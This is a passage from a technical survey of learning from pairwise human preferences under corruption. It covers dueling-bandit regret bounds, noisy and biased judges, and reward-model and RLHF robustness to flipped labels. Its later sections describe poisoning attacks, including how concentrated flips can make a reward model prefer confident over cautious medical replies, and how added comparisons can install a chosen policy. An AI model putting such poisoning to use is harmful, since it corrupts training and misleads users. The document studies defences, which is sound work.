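Regret can also rise gradually with the number of flips instead of jumping at a threshold. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for numerical rewards whose corruption term is linear in C in the version that knows C and quadratic in the version that doesn't. In a million rounds, the quadratic term is 10,000 for C = 100 and a million for C = 1,000, so the guarantee is again no longer useful once C reaches √T. He and colleagues note that their threshold gives a smaller bound over a wider range of budgets.

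### Why a weak adversary is easier to handle

Suppose a learner compares the two options in a random 1% of rounds and otherwise plays its current favourite against itself. In a million rounds it makes about 10,000 comparisons. A strong adversary can fake all of them at 0.2 flips each, or 2,000 flips. A weak adversary doesn't know when the next comparison will come, so it has to corrupt the answers in every round, which takes 200,000 flips. It can cause regret of about 200,000, or only one unit per flip.

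WIWR and Versatile-DB also pick at random, which is why they need no estimate of C. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, a strong adversary in ordinary bandits needs a budget of only order √T to force regret proportional to T, while a weak one needs a budget of order T.

Lykouris and colleagues use randomness differently, running several copies of a learner and choosing at random which one plays in each round. Some copies play often and others rarely. A copy that plays in 1% of rounds receives only about 1% of a weak adversary's corruption, so some copy always plays rarely enough to be reliable, even though the learner doesn't know how much corruption it faces. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues later developed COBE, a general method for converting an algorithm that needs to know C into one that doesn't. According to He and colleagues, combining COBE with their algorithm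 would give the same rate for an unknown budget as for a known one if the adversary is weak.

Di and colleagues point out that COBE doesn't work against a strong adversary, which can wait for the rounds in which a rarely used copy makes its comparisons, so using a copy rarely no longer protects it. Randomizing differently can't solve this problem, because the argument about 2R flips holds for every learner, including randomized ones.

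### Trading speed for tolerance in gradient methods

In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study this trade-off in two algorithms that search a continuous range of options. Each option is a point in d dimensions, and the learner compares its current point with a nearby one and uses the answer to decide which way to move. The strong adversary shifts the quality difference behind a comparison instead of flipping the answer. Its shifts add up to at most order T^ρ, and the learner doesn't know ρ.

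One algorithm, RoSMID, is for qualities that curve downward around a single best point, like the top of a rounded hill. Its step size shrinks as T^(−α), where the user chooses α between 1/2 and 1. Smaller steps mean that a false answer moves the learner less, but also that it approaches the best point more slowly. Cheng and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

dT^α + √d·T^((1−α)/2 + ρ) + dT^ρ

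up to logarithms, and that on some clean problem it is at least of order T^α.

The other algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent (DBGD), is older and also handles quality functions without this strong curvature. Its α lies between 0 and 1/4, and a smaller α makes the learner compare points that are farther apart. This adds regret but makes it harder for flipped comparisons to hide the true difference. DBGD's regret is at most of order √d(T^(1−α) + T^(α+ρ)), and at least of order T^(1−α) on some problem with no flipped comparisons.

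The table shows what these bounds imply for a few settings.

| Algorithm | α | Clean regret, at least | Regret stays sublinear for total corruption below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSMID | 1/2 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| RoSMID | 3/4 | T^0.75 | T^0.875 |
| DBGD | 1/4 | T^0.75 | T^0.75 |
| DBGD | 1/8 | T^0.875 | T^0.875 |

DBGD tolerates corruption of the same order as its clean regret, as in the two-option example. With α = 1/2, RoSMID has the optimal clean regret rate and still tolerates unknown corruption far above √T, which seems to contradict the theorem of He and colleagues.

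The difference comes from the shape of the hill. With two fixed options, the regret from a comparison and the flips needed to fake it are both proportional to the gap between the options. Near the top of a rounded hill, comparing points a distance x apart adds regret of order x², but hiding the slope between them takes corruption of order x. If the learner compares points about T^(−1/4) apart, its regret over T rounds is of order √T, while the adversary needs corruption of order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 and the corruption needed is about 32,000. The options in He and colleagues' proof are a fixed distance apart, so the learner cannot reduce its regret relative to the corruption needed by comparing closer points.

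Cheng and colleagues' lower bounds on clean regret apply only to these two algorithms with these settings. Linear algorithms such as RCDB widen their margins of error to tolerate corruption, and they consider it unclear whether this necessarily worsens clean regret. The argument with the neglected option shows that some loss is unavoidable for these algorithms too, once the tolerance exceeds order √T and the adversary is strong.

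Cheng and colleagues also ran both algorithms in simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, without giving them the corruption level. Regret grew more slowly than T for both, and RoSMID did best. But the simulated corruption shrank over time, so these runs don't show how either algorithm would perform against an adversary that saves its budget for the most damaging moment.

A sublinear regret bound can still be much larger than the rate without corruption. For RoSMID with α = 1/2, total corruption of order √T raises the bound from order √T to order T^0.75. RCDB, in its own linear setting, keeps its corruption-free rate with √T flips but has no guarantee when the number of flips exceeds its threshold.

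## Are honest mistakes easier to learn from than deliberate flips?

Random mistakes are much easier to learn from than deliberate flips. If a person gives the wrong answer one time in five, a dueling bandit needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons, but it still finds the best option. Systematic mistakes do far more harm. If people keep overlooking the same small difference in quality, or if several judges share a bias, regret can grow in proportion to the total error, as it does with deliberate flips, even if people's errors shrink over time.

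### Answers that are wrong at random

Suppose a person reverses each answer by accident with probability q, whichever option won. An option that truly wins with probability 1/2 + Δ then appears to win with probability

(1/2 + Δ)(1 − q) + (1/2 − Δ)q = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)Δ

Flipping each comparison at random with probability q multiplies the observed preference gap by 1 − 2q. The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over the gap squared, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many. Each of these comparisons still adds the true gap to regret, so regret grows by the same factor. The table applies Komiyama and colleagues' lower bound for clean comparisons to two options with a gap of 0.1 over a million rounds, where the largest possible regret is 200,000.

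| Share of answers reversed | Better option appears to win | Comparisons needed, relative to no errors | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 70 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 | 110 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 | 190 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 1,700 |
| 45% | 51% | 100 | 6,900 |

For any q below one half, regret on a fixed table still grows only as log T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The learner doesn't need to know q, because the answers look like clean answers from another table in which every preference is weaker but the Condorcet winner is the same. An algorithm designed for clean comparisons therefore still finds that winner.

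Random errors do little harm for their number because they reverse losses as well as wins. At q = 0.2, the learner in the table compares the two options about 1,900 times, and the better one truly wins about 1,150 of these comparisons. Errors turn about 230 of those wins into losses and about 150 losses into wins. These roughly 380 errors add about 120 to regret. An adversary who chooses which answers to reverse needs only about 140 flips to make a learner with a clean regret of 70 pick the wrong option for almost the whole game.

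In the worst case over all gaps, random errors increase regret by an even smaller factor. They multiply the order-√T regret by 1/(1 − 2q), which is 1.7 at q = 0.2 and 5 at q = 0.4. This factor grows more slowly than the number of comparisons needed to detect a gap because a learner that misses a small gap doesn't lose much.

Random errors are slightly harder to handle when options have features and the learner fits a link function. The errors turn the link function σ(x) into q + (1 − 2q)σ(x), which is also a valid link function, with every slope multiplied by 1 − 2q. A learner that knows q can use this new link and lose only the factor above. A learner that keeps the logistic link underestimates the differences between options. At q = 0.2, an option that is better by 1 appears better by 0.57, and one that is better by 6 appears better by only 1.4. Because large differences shrink proportionally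 more than small ones, the fitted weights can be wrong in their proportions as well as their size.

The error rate may also differ from pair to pair. As long as it stays below one half for every pair, the better option is still more likely to win each comparison. But if people misjudge a pair more than half the time, the answers about that pair favour the worse option however often the learner asks, which makes these errors more like an adversary's flips.

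### People whose errors fade

Cheng and colleagues think it is too pessimistic to treat ordinary people as adversaries. They cite behavioural studies in which people refine their preferences as they gain experience with a system. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a person comparing two options in round t misjudges the difference in quality by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2 and a constant of 1, the error is at most 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000. Over T rounds, the errors add up to at most order T^ρ.

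Within this limit, the error can still be as harmful as possible and, like a strong adversary's flips, may depend on the pair, the true qualities and everything that happened before. But a misjudged quality only changes the probability of each answer, whereas a flip reverses the answer itself. With the logistic link, an error of 0.01 changes a win probability by at most 0.25 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues' lower bound suggests that this restriction doesn't make learning easier, though they had hoped it would. Under the bound, every learner has regret of at least order d·max(√T, T^ρ) on some problem, even if the learner knows ρ. The d·T^ρ part has the same order as the bound dC for flips, with T^ρ in place of the corruption budget C.

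An example with two options shows where the T^ρ comes from. Take a million rounds, ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1. The limit on the error falls throughout the game and ends at 0.032. Suppose one option is better than the other by exactly 0.032, and the person never notices. This error is within the limit in every round, and the answers are fair coin tosses whichever option is better. The learner makes two million picks, and each adds 0.032 to its regret in one of the two cases. The two regrets therefore sum to about 63,000, so at least one of them is about 32,000 or more. That is T^0.75, whereas √T is 1,000.

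Requiring errors to fade doesn't help here because it doesn't rule out a small error that never goes away. With the logistic link, the person in the example would have to overlook a difference that should make the better option win 50.8% of the time.

The proof by Cheng and colleagues extends this idea to options described by d numbers. An option a has quality θ·a − |a|²/2, so the best option is the preference vector θ itself. Each coordinate of θ is either +β or −β, and the learner has to find the signs. The proof first assumes that the learner sees numerical rewards. The person's error lowers the reward by βaᵢ if coordinate i of θ is positive and raises it by βaᵢ if it is negative, so the learner sees the same rewards for either sign and gets it wrong half the time on average. Each wrong sign adds at least β²/2 to regret per round, so the d signs together add at least dβ²/4 on average.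 With β² = T^(ρ−1) and a constant of 1, the total over T rounds is at least dT^ρ/4. The proof then transfers the result to comparisons by using a linear link function.

The factor d in this argument is doubtful. The error cancels only one coordinate, but the proof adds up the loss from all d coordinates as if the error hid them all. Hiding every sign at once requires an error as large as dβ², which is d times what the proof allows. Making β² d times smaller keeps the error within the limit, but then the factor d cancels and regret is of order T^ρ. The same step appears in the paper's second proof, for qualities that are linear in the features. This problem doesn't affect the dependence on T or the d√T part, which comes from earlier work on clean feedback.

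Cheng and colleagues write only that their result hints that fading errors are no easier to learn from than arbitrary ones. One reason for caution is that the lower bounds for flips concern problems with a fixed table or linear qualities, while theirs concerns a continuous range of options with a quality that curves down from a single peak. An adversary with flips can imitate a person with fading errors, since lowering a win probability by one percentage point takes one flip per 100 comparisons on average. So flips are at least as harmful for a given total, up to constants. Whether they are more harmful is open in this setting, because the known guarantees against errors that don't fade are weaker.

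### How RoSMID uses the fading

If RoSMID is given ρ and the errors fade, its regret is of order d·max(√T, T^ρ) up to logarithms. It estimates the slope of the hill from each comparison of two nearby points. Its step size is now √(log T)/(d·T^max(1/2, ρ)), which shrinks when the person is less reliable. For T = 100,000, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the steps about 18 times smaller. RoSMID also places the two points in each comparison up to four times as far apart, which makes the true difference between them easier to detect.

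The distance between the two points being compared shrinks over time at a rate of about 1/√t, so an error of a given size distorts the estimated slope in proportion to √t. The person's error also shrinks, as t^(ρ−1), so the distortion scales only as t^(ρ−1/2).

A distorted slope also does less harm when the current point is already near the top. The proof uses this repeatedly, starting from a crude regret bound of order T^((1+ρ)/2). A learner with this regret must spend most of its time fairly close to the best point, so the distortions add less regret than the crude analysis assumed, which gives a smaller bound. The smaller bound implies that the learner stays even closer, so the argument can be repeated. Each pass halves the distance between the exponent and ρ. For ρ = 0.75, the exponents are 0.875, 0.8125, 0.781 and so on, approaching 0.75.

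Only this last part of the proof needs the errors to shrink over time. If the person could put all the error in late rounds, when the points are close together, the distortions would be larger than the proof allows.

In their simulations, which use the logistic link, Cheng and colleagues also ran RoSMID with ρ known, averaging five runs for each value of ρ. They estimated the power of t at which regret grew by fitting a line to the regret curve on logarithmic axes. The estimate was below ρ for every ρ that was at least 0.5 and less than 1. This agrees with the upper bound, but they fitted the line to only the last 1% of the rounds, which is a very short stretch on a logarithmic scale.

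When the algorithms in the tests didn't know ρ, a simple method called Sparring did about as well as RoSMID. Like Versatile-DB, Sparring has two ordinary bandit learners play each other, but the version tested has no regret guarantee. Errors designed to hide the best option might have led to a difference in performance between Sparring and RoSMID.

### Several judges for each comparison

A natural remedy for people's mistakes is to ask more people. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this helps. In each round, their learner chooses a policy, which is a rule for acting over a sequence of steps, and runs it once. Each of M judges (who could be annotators, experts or automated scoring models) then compares the result with one from a fixed reference policy. Regret is the amount by which the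 learner's policies fall short of the best policy's chance of beating the reference, according to an ideal judge.

Each real judge has its own probability of preferring the learner's result. For every judge, the distance between this probability and the ideal one, added up over all T rounds, is at most ω. Roughly, ω is the average number of flips that would have the same effect on one judge's answers.

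If the learner knows how its actions affect what happens next, the regret of the algorithm by Shi and colleagues is of order

d√(T/M) + dω

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of ordinary randomness, and asking M judges reduces it by √M. The second term comes from the judges' deviations and doesn't fall as M grows. The table shows √(T/M) + ω for a million rounds, leaving out d and the constants, when every judge leans the same way by the same amount in every round.

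| Each judge's lean | ω | 1 judge | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,100 |

With a lean of one percentage point, 99 additional judges reduce the total by less than a tenth.

The lower bound of Shi and colleagues has the same two parts. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which regret is at least of order √(T/M) or ω, whichever is larger. The first part holds even without biased judges, on a problem where one of d policies beats the reference slightly more than half the time and the others beat it exactly half the time. One answer gives at most 4Δ² of information about a gap of Δ, and M independent answers give M times as much. Finding the better policy therefore takes M times fewer rounds, and for the hardest choice of Δ, regret falls by a factor of √M.

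The second part uses the two-world argument again. One of two policies beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T and the other with probability 1/2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Every judge answers by tossing a fair coin, so the answers don't help the learner find the better policy. A judge's answers deviate from the ideal only when the learner picks the better policy, and then only by ω/T, so the total deviation over T rounds is at most ω. Regret is still at least ω/2 in one of the two cases. With ω = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, the judges only have to miss the difference between 51% and 50%, and adding more judges doesn't help because they all miss it.

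The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d in the ω term, so it isn't settled how much bias adds to regret in problems with many features. The gain from more judges also depends on the judges erring independently once the pair is fixed, and on the learner knowing how its actions affect what happens next. If the learner doesn't know this, regret has another term of order √(H²d³T), where H is the number of steps in a run and d now counts the features of the environment. With ten steps, five features and a million rounds, this term is about 112,000 before constants, and more judges don't reduce it because they all judge the same runs.

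The algorithm averages the judges' answers and gives less weight to rounds in which it is uncertain, much as RCDB does. Shi and colleagues show why the weights are needed with a learner that pools all answers equally and allows only for random noise. For some judges with a total deviation of ω, this learner has regret of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. In the middle row of the table, that is 100,000 instead of 200. (For the decisive step of this proof, they rely on earlier results about corrupted numerical rewards.)

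The budget ω can overstate the harm. If only one judge in ten is biased, the average answer deviates a tenth as much as that judge's, so a much smaller ω would describe the problem. The budget also treats random errors as if they were deliberate. If the best policy should beat the reference 60% of the time but every judge reverses 20% of its answers at random, the policy appears to win 56% of the time. These deviations of four percentage points add up to 40,000 over a million rounds, but the errors only raise the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 2.8.

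### Preferences that change every round

Shi and colleagues treat every departure from the ideal judge as an error, but a person's preferences can change. A viewer may want one kind of film in the morning and another in the evening, and both answers are correct when the viewer gives them. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) puts no limit on how much preferences can change. Before the game starts, an adversary chooses a table of win probabilities for every round. The learner then picks a pair each round and sees an answer drawn from that round's table.

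Such a sequence may not have a Condorcet winner, because the option that beats all others in one round may lose to them in the next. Saha and colleagues instead use each option's Borda score, which is its chance of beating another option drawn uniformly at random. The best option, called the Borda winner, has the highest total score over the game. Regret in each round is the Borda winner's score in that round minus the average score of the two options the learner picked.

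The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner even when the table never changes. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is only 0.55, while B's is 0.675 because B beats C so often.

Saha and colleagues prove that, with at least four options, every learner has regret of at least order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) on some sequence of tables. In their hard problem, half the options are strong and half are weak. Strong options beat weak ones 90% of the time, and two options from the same half are evenly matched. One strong option is slightly better because it beats weak options with probability 0.9 + ε.

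The learner can find the best option only by comparing strong options with weak ones, since comparisons between strong options come out even. Each comparison with a weak option adds about 0.2 to regret, because the weak option scores 0.3 and the best one about 0.7. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons for each strong option, so the total regret from these comparisons is of order K/ε². If the learner settles on the wrong strong option, it loses about ε/2 per round. These two sources of regret balance when ε is of order (K/T)^(1/3). With ten options and a million rounds, ε is about 0.02, and each source contributes regret of order 21,500.

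The table in this problem never changes, so the T^(2/3) rate comes from how Saha and colleagues score the options. If regret is measured by preference gaps, a learner could pick any strong option and have no regret, since it is evenly matched with the best one. For a similar reason, Versatile-DB has a worst-case bound of order √(KT) for any sequence of tables. Its regret compares the best fixed option with the options the learner picked, so results against weak options matter only if the learner picks weak options.

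Saha and colleagues' algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with average regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). It draws both options independently from the same probability distribution. When the first option wins, the algorithm gives it a score divided by the probabilities of both draws, so that the estimates equal the true win rates on average. Dividing by two small probabilities makes the estimates noisy, so the algorithm must sometimes choose options uniformly at random. With ten options and a million rounds, it does this for about 2.8% of its picks.

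When one option's average Borda score stays at least Δ ahead of every other's throughout the game, regret falls to order K/Δ², up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order. In an ordinary bandit problem with a fixed gap, regret would be of order K/Δ. It is higher here because, as in the hard problem above, telling two good options apart may require comparing them with bad ones.

These guarantees hold however much the adversary changes the preferences, but they don't protect a learner from flipped comparisons. Suppose option 1 truly beats option 2 60% of the time, and an adversary reverses this preference in 60% of the rounds. In the tables the learner faces, option 2 wins 52% of the time on average and is the Borda winner. A learner that always plays option 2 therefore has zero regret by the measure of Saha and colleagues. Under the true preferences, each of its two picks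 per round falls short by 0.1, so its regret after a million rounds is 200,000, the largest possible.

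## Do the limits carry over to reward models and policies trained on comparisons?

The limits carry over, and a fixed dataset can make them worse. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons so that it can score outputs, then use those scores to train a policy. If an adversary flips a fixed share of the comparisons, collecting more of them doesn't remove the harm. The harm can also be many times the flipped share, because the learner can't compare a doubtful pair again. For rankings, there is an exact condition for when corruption makes the true scores unrecoverable. For policies trained on a fixed dataset, most results are guarantees for particular algorithms.

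### From a number of flips to a share of the data

People who collect comparisons are more likely to know the share of false answers, such as one in a hundred, than the total budget C. If the adversary flips a share ε of T comparisons, then C = εT, and the two-option lower bound of C/2 becomes ε/2 per round.

With ε at 1%, the adversary can flip 10,000 comparisons in a million rounds and force regret of 5,000, or 0.005 per round. In a hundred million rounds it can flip a million comparisons, and regret is still at least 0.005 per round. Regret per round from ordinary randomness does shrink. If the total is √T, it falls from 0.001 per round after a million rounds to 0.0001 after a hundred million.

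RCDB can withstand only about √T flips while keeping the regret rate it has on clean data. A constant share ε of flips also exceeds this limit once T is large enough, and a 1% share does so when T passes 10,000. To withstand that many flips, RCDB has to set its tolerance to εT, which makes its regret proportional to T.

With d features and a strong adversary that flips a fraction ε of comparisons, the corruption term dC/κ becomes dε/κ per round. In the construction that hides the best of d options, regret is ε(d − 4)/8 per round with probability at least one half. With 100 options and 1% of comparisons flipped, that is 0.12 per round, out of a possible 0.5.

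### Reversing a preference in a fixed dataset

A reward model usually learns from comparisons collected in advance, so the adversary can look through the whole dataset before choosing which answers to flip. Performance is measured by how far the final policy falls short of the best one, not by losses during collection. Agarwal and colleagues draw the same distinction between their bandit problem, where regret accumulates over time, and estimating quality scores from a fixed set of comparisons.

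The two-world argument still works. If the adversary flips a share ε of the comparisons between two options, then in at least one of the two worlds a policy that has to choose one of the options has an average shortfall of at least ε/2, however large the dataset is.

An adversary can do more damage by concentrating its flips. As in the two-world proof, reversing a preference with gap Δ requires flipping a fraction 2Δ of the comparisons between the two options. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 ask whether a cautious or a confident reply to a medical question is better. People choose the cautious reply 1,400 times, or 70%. If the adversary flips 800 of those choices, the cautious reply has 600 and the confident one has 1,400. The 800 flips are 0.8% of the dataset, so an adversary who may flip 1% has 200 left.

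A reward model with the logistic link, fitted to the original 2,000 answers, would score the cautious reply 0.85 higher. After the flips, it scores the confident reply 0.85 higher. Half as many flips on these comparisons, 400, would produce a tie. If the adversary had spread its 1,000 flips evenly over the dataset, only 20 would have fallen on these comparisons. The cautious reply would still have won at least 69% of them and scored at least 0.80 higher.

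The harm to users depends on how often they ask medical questions. A policy that always gives the confident reply loses 0.2 in win probability on each one. If 2% of requests are medical, as in the dataset, the average loss is 0.004 per request, or half the flipped share of 0.8%. If every request is medical, the loss is 0.2, or 25 times the flipped share.

The example assumes that the model learns how to rank medical replies only from the 2,000 medical comparisons. Suppose instead that caution is a single feature that also decides 20,000 other comparisons, with the cautious option winning 70% of them. The 800 flips then lower the cautious option's share of wins from 70% to about 66%, and the model still ranks it higher.

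### Why rare comparisons matter

The factor d in the online lower bound has the same cause, since a learner with many options can compare each one only a few times. The person who collected a fixed dataset has already decided how often each option appears in it.

Suppose a dataset compares 100 options equally often, so each appears in 2% of the comparisons. The best option beats the others 70% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. To hide the best option, the adversary has to flip the results of a fifth of the comparisons that include it, or 0.4% of the dataset. A policy trained on the result can do no better than guess among the 100 options, and will almost always lose 0.2 per request. That loss is 50 times the fraction of comparisons flipped, and with d options the ratio is about d/2. If the best option appeared in only one comparison in 1,000, 20 flips among 100,000 comparisons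 would hide it.

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can give more of them to options it is unsure about. With a fixed dataset, any guarantee has to assume something about which comparisons the data include, known as coverage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bounds how far flipped labels can move a policy. The bound grows with the share of flipped labels, and also when the data cover some direction poorly.

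### When can a ranking be recovered?

For rankings, the role of coverage is known exactly. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) uses a model in which each option i has a positive weight wᵢ and beats option j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). This is the logistic link with log wᵢ as the quality score. The dataset contains win rates for some of the pairs. An adversary who knows the true weights can change the win rates of some pairs, delete pairs or add false ones.

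The theorem assumes that every uncorrupted win rate is exact, as it would be after unlimited comparisons. The true weights can then be recovered if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, more than half of the pairs with one option in each group are uncorrupted.

The reason is that any false list of weights inflates some options more than others, relative to the truth. If we separate the options it inflates most from the rest, every uncorrupted pair across this division contradicts the list, because the list has the ratio of the two weights wrong. So if most pairs across every division are uncorrupted, each false list disagrees with most pairs across some division, while the true weights never do. But if the adversary controls half of the pairs across some division, it can rewrite them to match a false list, and the learner can't tell which list is true.

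The paper gives an example with five options and seven compared pairs. The options have weights 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, so option 1 is the worst and option 5 the best. Three of the pairs compare option 1 or 2 with option 3, 4 or 5. The adversary changes the win rates of these three pairs so that all seven fit the weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. Option 2 is now the best and option 1 is second, and the data still look consistent. With 100 comparisons per pair, this would take about 88 flips out of 700.

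Far fewer changes are enough when two groups of options are barely connected. For example, two groups of 50 options might have every pair inside each group compared, plus 50 pairs linking the groups, with each option in one linking pair. That makes 2,500 pairs. The adversary can make it impossible to tell how the two groups rank against each other by corrupting 25 of the linking pairs, 1% of the total. No option has more than one corrupted pair among its 50. In two real datasets, of GIFs and YouTube videos, the authors found divisions where a single corrupted pair is enough.

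The limit is much higher if the compared pairs are chosen at random, with enough pairs per option. The weights can then be recovered if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each option's pairs, while an adversary who corrupts more can prevent recovery. The threshold is a quarter because, when the options are divided into two equal halves, about half of each option's pairs cross the division. An adversary who uses its whole quarter on those pairs controls half of them.

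Above these limits, no algorithm works, however much computing power it has. The algorithm in the same paper tolerates much less corruption. It uses the fact that when the win rates are exact, the odds of winning multiply to 1 around any cycle of options. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then C should beat A with odds of 1 to 6. A cycle with a different product must contain a corrupted pair. The algorithm looks for such cycles, removes the pairs that best explain them, and estimates the weights from the rest.

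With n options and an average of m pairs per option, the proof covers corruption of up to log m/(125 log n) of each option's pairs, which is never more than 0.8%. With 1,000 options, each option needs about 170 pairs before the proof covers even one corrupted pair. In simulations with 50 options, the errors of two standard methods grew steadily with the corrupted share, while the algorithm's error stayed flat until the share became too large, so the proof's limit is probably too cautious.

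Below that limit, the error shrinks as the number of comparisons per pair grows, at the same rate as without corruption. This is consistent with the permanent loss of ε/2 because the theorem limits the number of corrupted pairs, not the number of flips. An adversary who flips one comparison in 100 on every pair has corrupted every pair, which is far beyond the limit. Such an adversary can shift all the win rates slightly to fit a slightly false list of weights, so redundant pairs help only if many of them are completely clean.

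Sometimes corruption affects people instead of pairs. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) studies malicious voters who mislead Rank Centrality, a widely used ranking method. Its algorithms need the number of voters per pair to grow with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas a constant number is enough when everyone is honest.

### Training a policy on a corrupted dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) goes from scores to policies. Each comparison in the dataset is between two runs of H steps. The reward at each step and the probabilities of what happens next are linear in d features. Preferences between the runs follow the logistic link. An attacker inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of it, changing the answers, the recorded runs or both.

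Their method first fits the weights of a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that are least probable under the fit, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. It then trains a policy with an algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data. When coverage is weaker, the method keeps every set of reward weights that fits the data almost as well as the best fit, and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favorable of them.

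How much the policy loses depends on which of three coverage conditions holds:

- With uniform coverage, the compared runs differ substantially in every direction of the feature space, including directions that no good policy would use. The loss is then nearly proportional to ε.
- With a low relative condition number, the data need to cover only the directions that matter for judging a good policy. The loss is of order ε^(1/4).
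- If, in addition, the average features of a good policy lie in well-covered directions (a bounded generalized coverage ratio), the loss is of order √ε.

The table compares these rates, leaving out constants and the dependence on H, d and coverage. The first column uses the more exact form from Mandal and colleagues, ε·exp(√log(1/ε)).

| Corrupted share ε | Uniform coverage | Bounded coverage ratio | Low relative condition number |
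|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Halving the loss in the last column requires reducing the corrupted share by a factor of 16. The guarantees also require a very large dataset. With single-step runs, ten features and 1% corruption, the ε^(1/4) rate requires about 10¹¹ comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The √ε rate requires about 10⁸ if the coverage ratio is 1.

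The theorem for uniform coverage also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, and the medical example fails this condition. Here ξ measures coverage and is roughly the average squared difference between compared runs in the least covered direction. If medical replies have their own feature direction, and the two replies in each medical comparison differ by 1 along it, then ξ is at most 0.02. The theorem therefore applies only up to 0.4% corruption, or 400 flips, which is exactly enough to turn the 70/30 preference into a tie.

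Trimming, which drops the comparisons that fit the model worst, can't recover this preference either. After 800 flips, 1,400 of the 2,000 answers favor the confident reply. A model fitted to them assigns the lowest probability to the 600 answers that favor the cautious reply, all of which are honest, so trimming removes honest answers first. Trimming helps only when there are too few false answers to change which answers fit worst.

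All three rates are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and another algorithm might lose less. The lower bound of ε/2 means that no algorithm can do better than a loss proportional to ε, so the rate for uniform coverage is close to the best possible. It's less clear whether the slower rates are necessary. Coverage is poor in the medical example, and the loss is a large multiple of ε, but it is still proportional to ε, so the example gives no reason to expect √ε. Mandal and colleagues note that for numerical rewards, a low relative condition number is already enough to get a rate of √ε.

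### Several agents, and rare bad outcomes

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to several agents that act together, each with its own preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The loss is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating.

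Finding an equilibrium among several agents requires broader data coverage, because a learner can't recognize an equilibrium without knowing what happens when an agent deviates from it. Suppose two agents each have ten plans, with no features in common. Uniform coverage requires data on all 100 combinations. The paper's weaker condition requires data on one equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent, which is 19 combinations. With five agents, the numbers are 100,000 and 46.

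With n agents, the loss is nearly proportional to nε under uniform coverage and of order n√ε under the weaker condition. The factor n appears because the loss is summed over agents. These are guarantees for particular algorithms, and the result that a linear dependence on ε is optimal comes from earlier work on numerical rewards. Finding a Nash equilibrium in this way is also computationally intractable. The authors therefore give a faster algorithm, also with loss of order n√ε, for a looser goal called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a common lottery picks the plans and no agent would gain by opting out beforehand.

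The effect of flips can also grow when a developer cares mainly about bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average result over the worst share α of its runs. Their learner isn't limited to a fixed dataset. In each of K rounds it runs a policy and learns whether a person prefers the result to a fixed reference run. A strong adversary may flip up to C of these answers, and the learner knows C. Their algorithm weights the answers as RCDB does, and its regret is of order

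(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

up to logarithms and smaller terms. If α is 5%, the clean term is about 4.5 times as large as for an average over all runs, while the corruption term is 20 times as large.

The bound is for one algorithm, but a small example suggests that the factor 1/α applies more generally. Suppose 5% of runs go badly under each of two policies, and the policies differ only in how bad those runs are. A bad run beats the reference 40% of the time under one policy and 30% under the other. The adversary can hide this difference by flipping one in ten of the answers for one policy's bad runs, which is one in 200 of the answers for all its runs. The hidden difference is 0.5 percentage points if the developer averages over all runs but 10 points if the developer looks only at the worst 5%, so each flip does 20 times as much harm in the second case.

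Ni and Lai don't need to assume that a dataset covers the good options, because their learner chooses which policies to run. But like RCDB, it gives little weight to answers about unfamiliar runs.

### How many false comparisons install a chosen policy?

An attacker may want the learner to end up with a particular policy, not just a bad one. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, count how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to produce a target policy, within some tolerance. They assume the attacker knows the learner's method, can construct pairs of outputs with any difference in features, and doesn't change the existing answers.

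Adding false comparisons is less efficient than flipping existing ones, because each addition changes the margin between two options by one, while each flip changes it by two. In the medical example, the attacker would need to add 800 false comparisons to produce a tie, instead of flipping 400. To turn 70/30 into 30/70, it would need about 2,670 additions instead of 800 flips.

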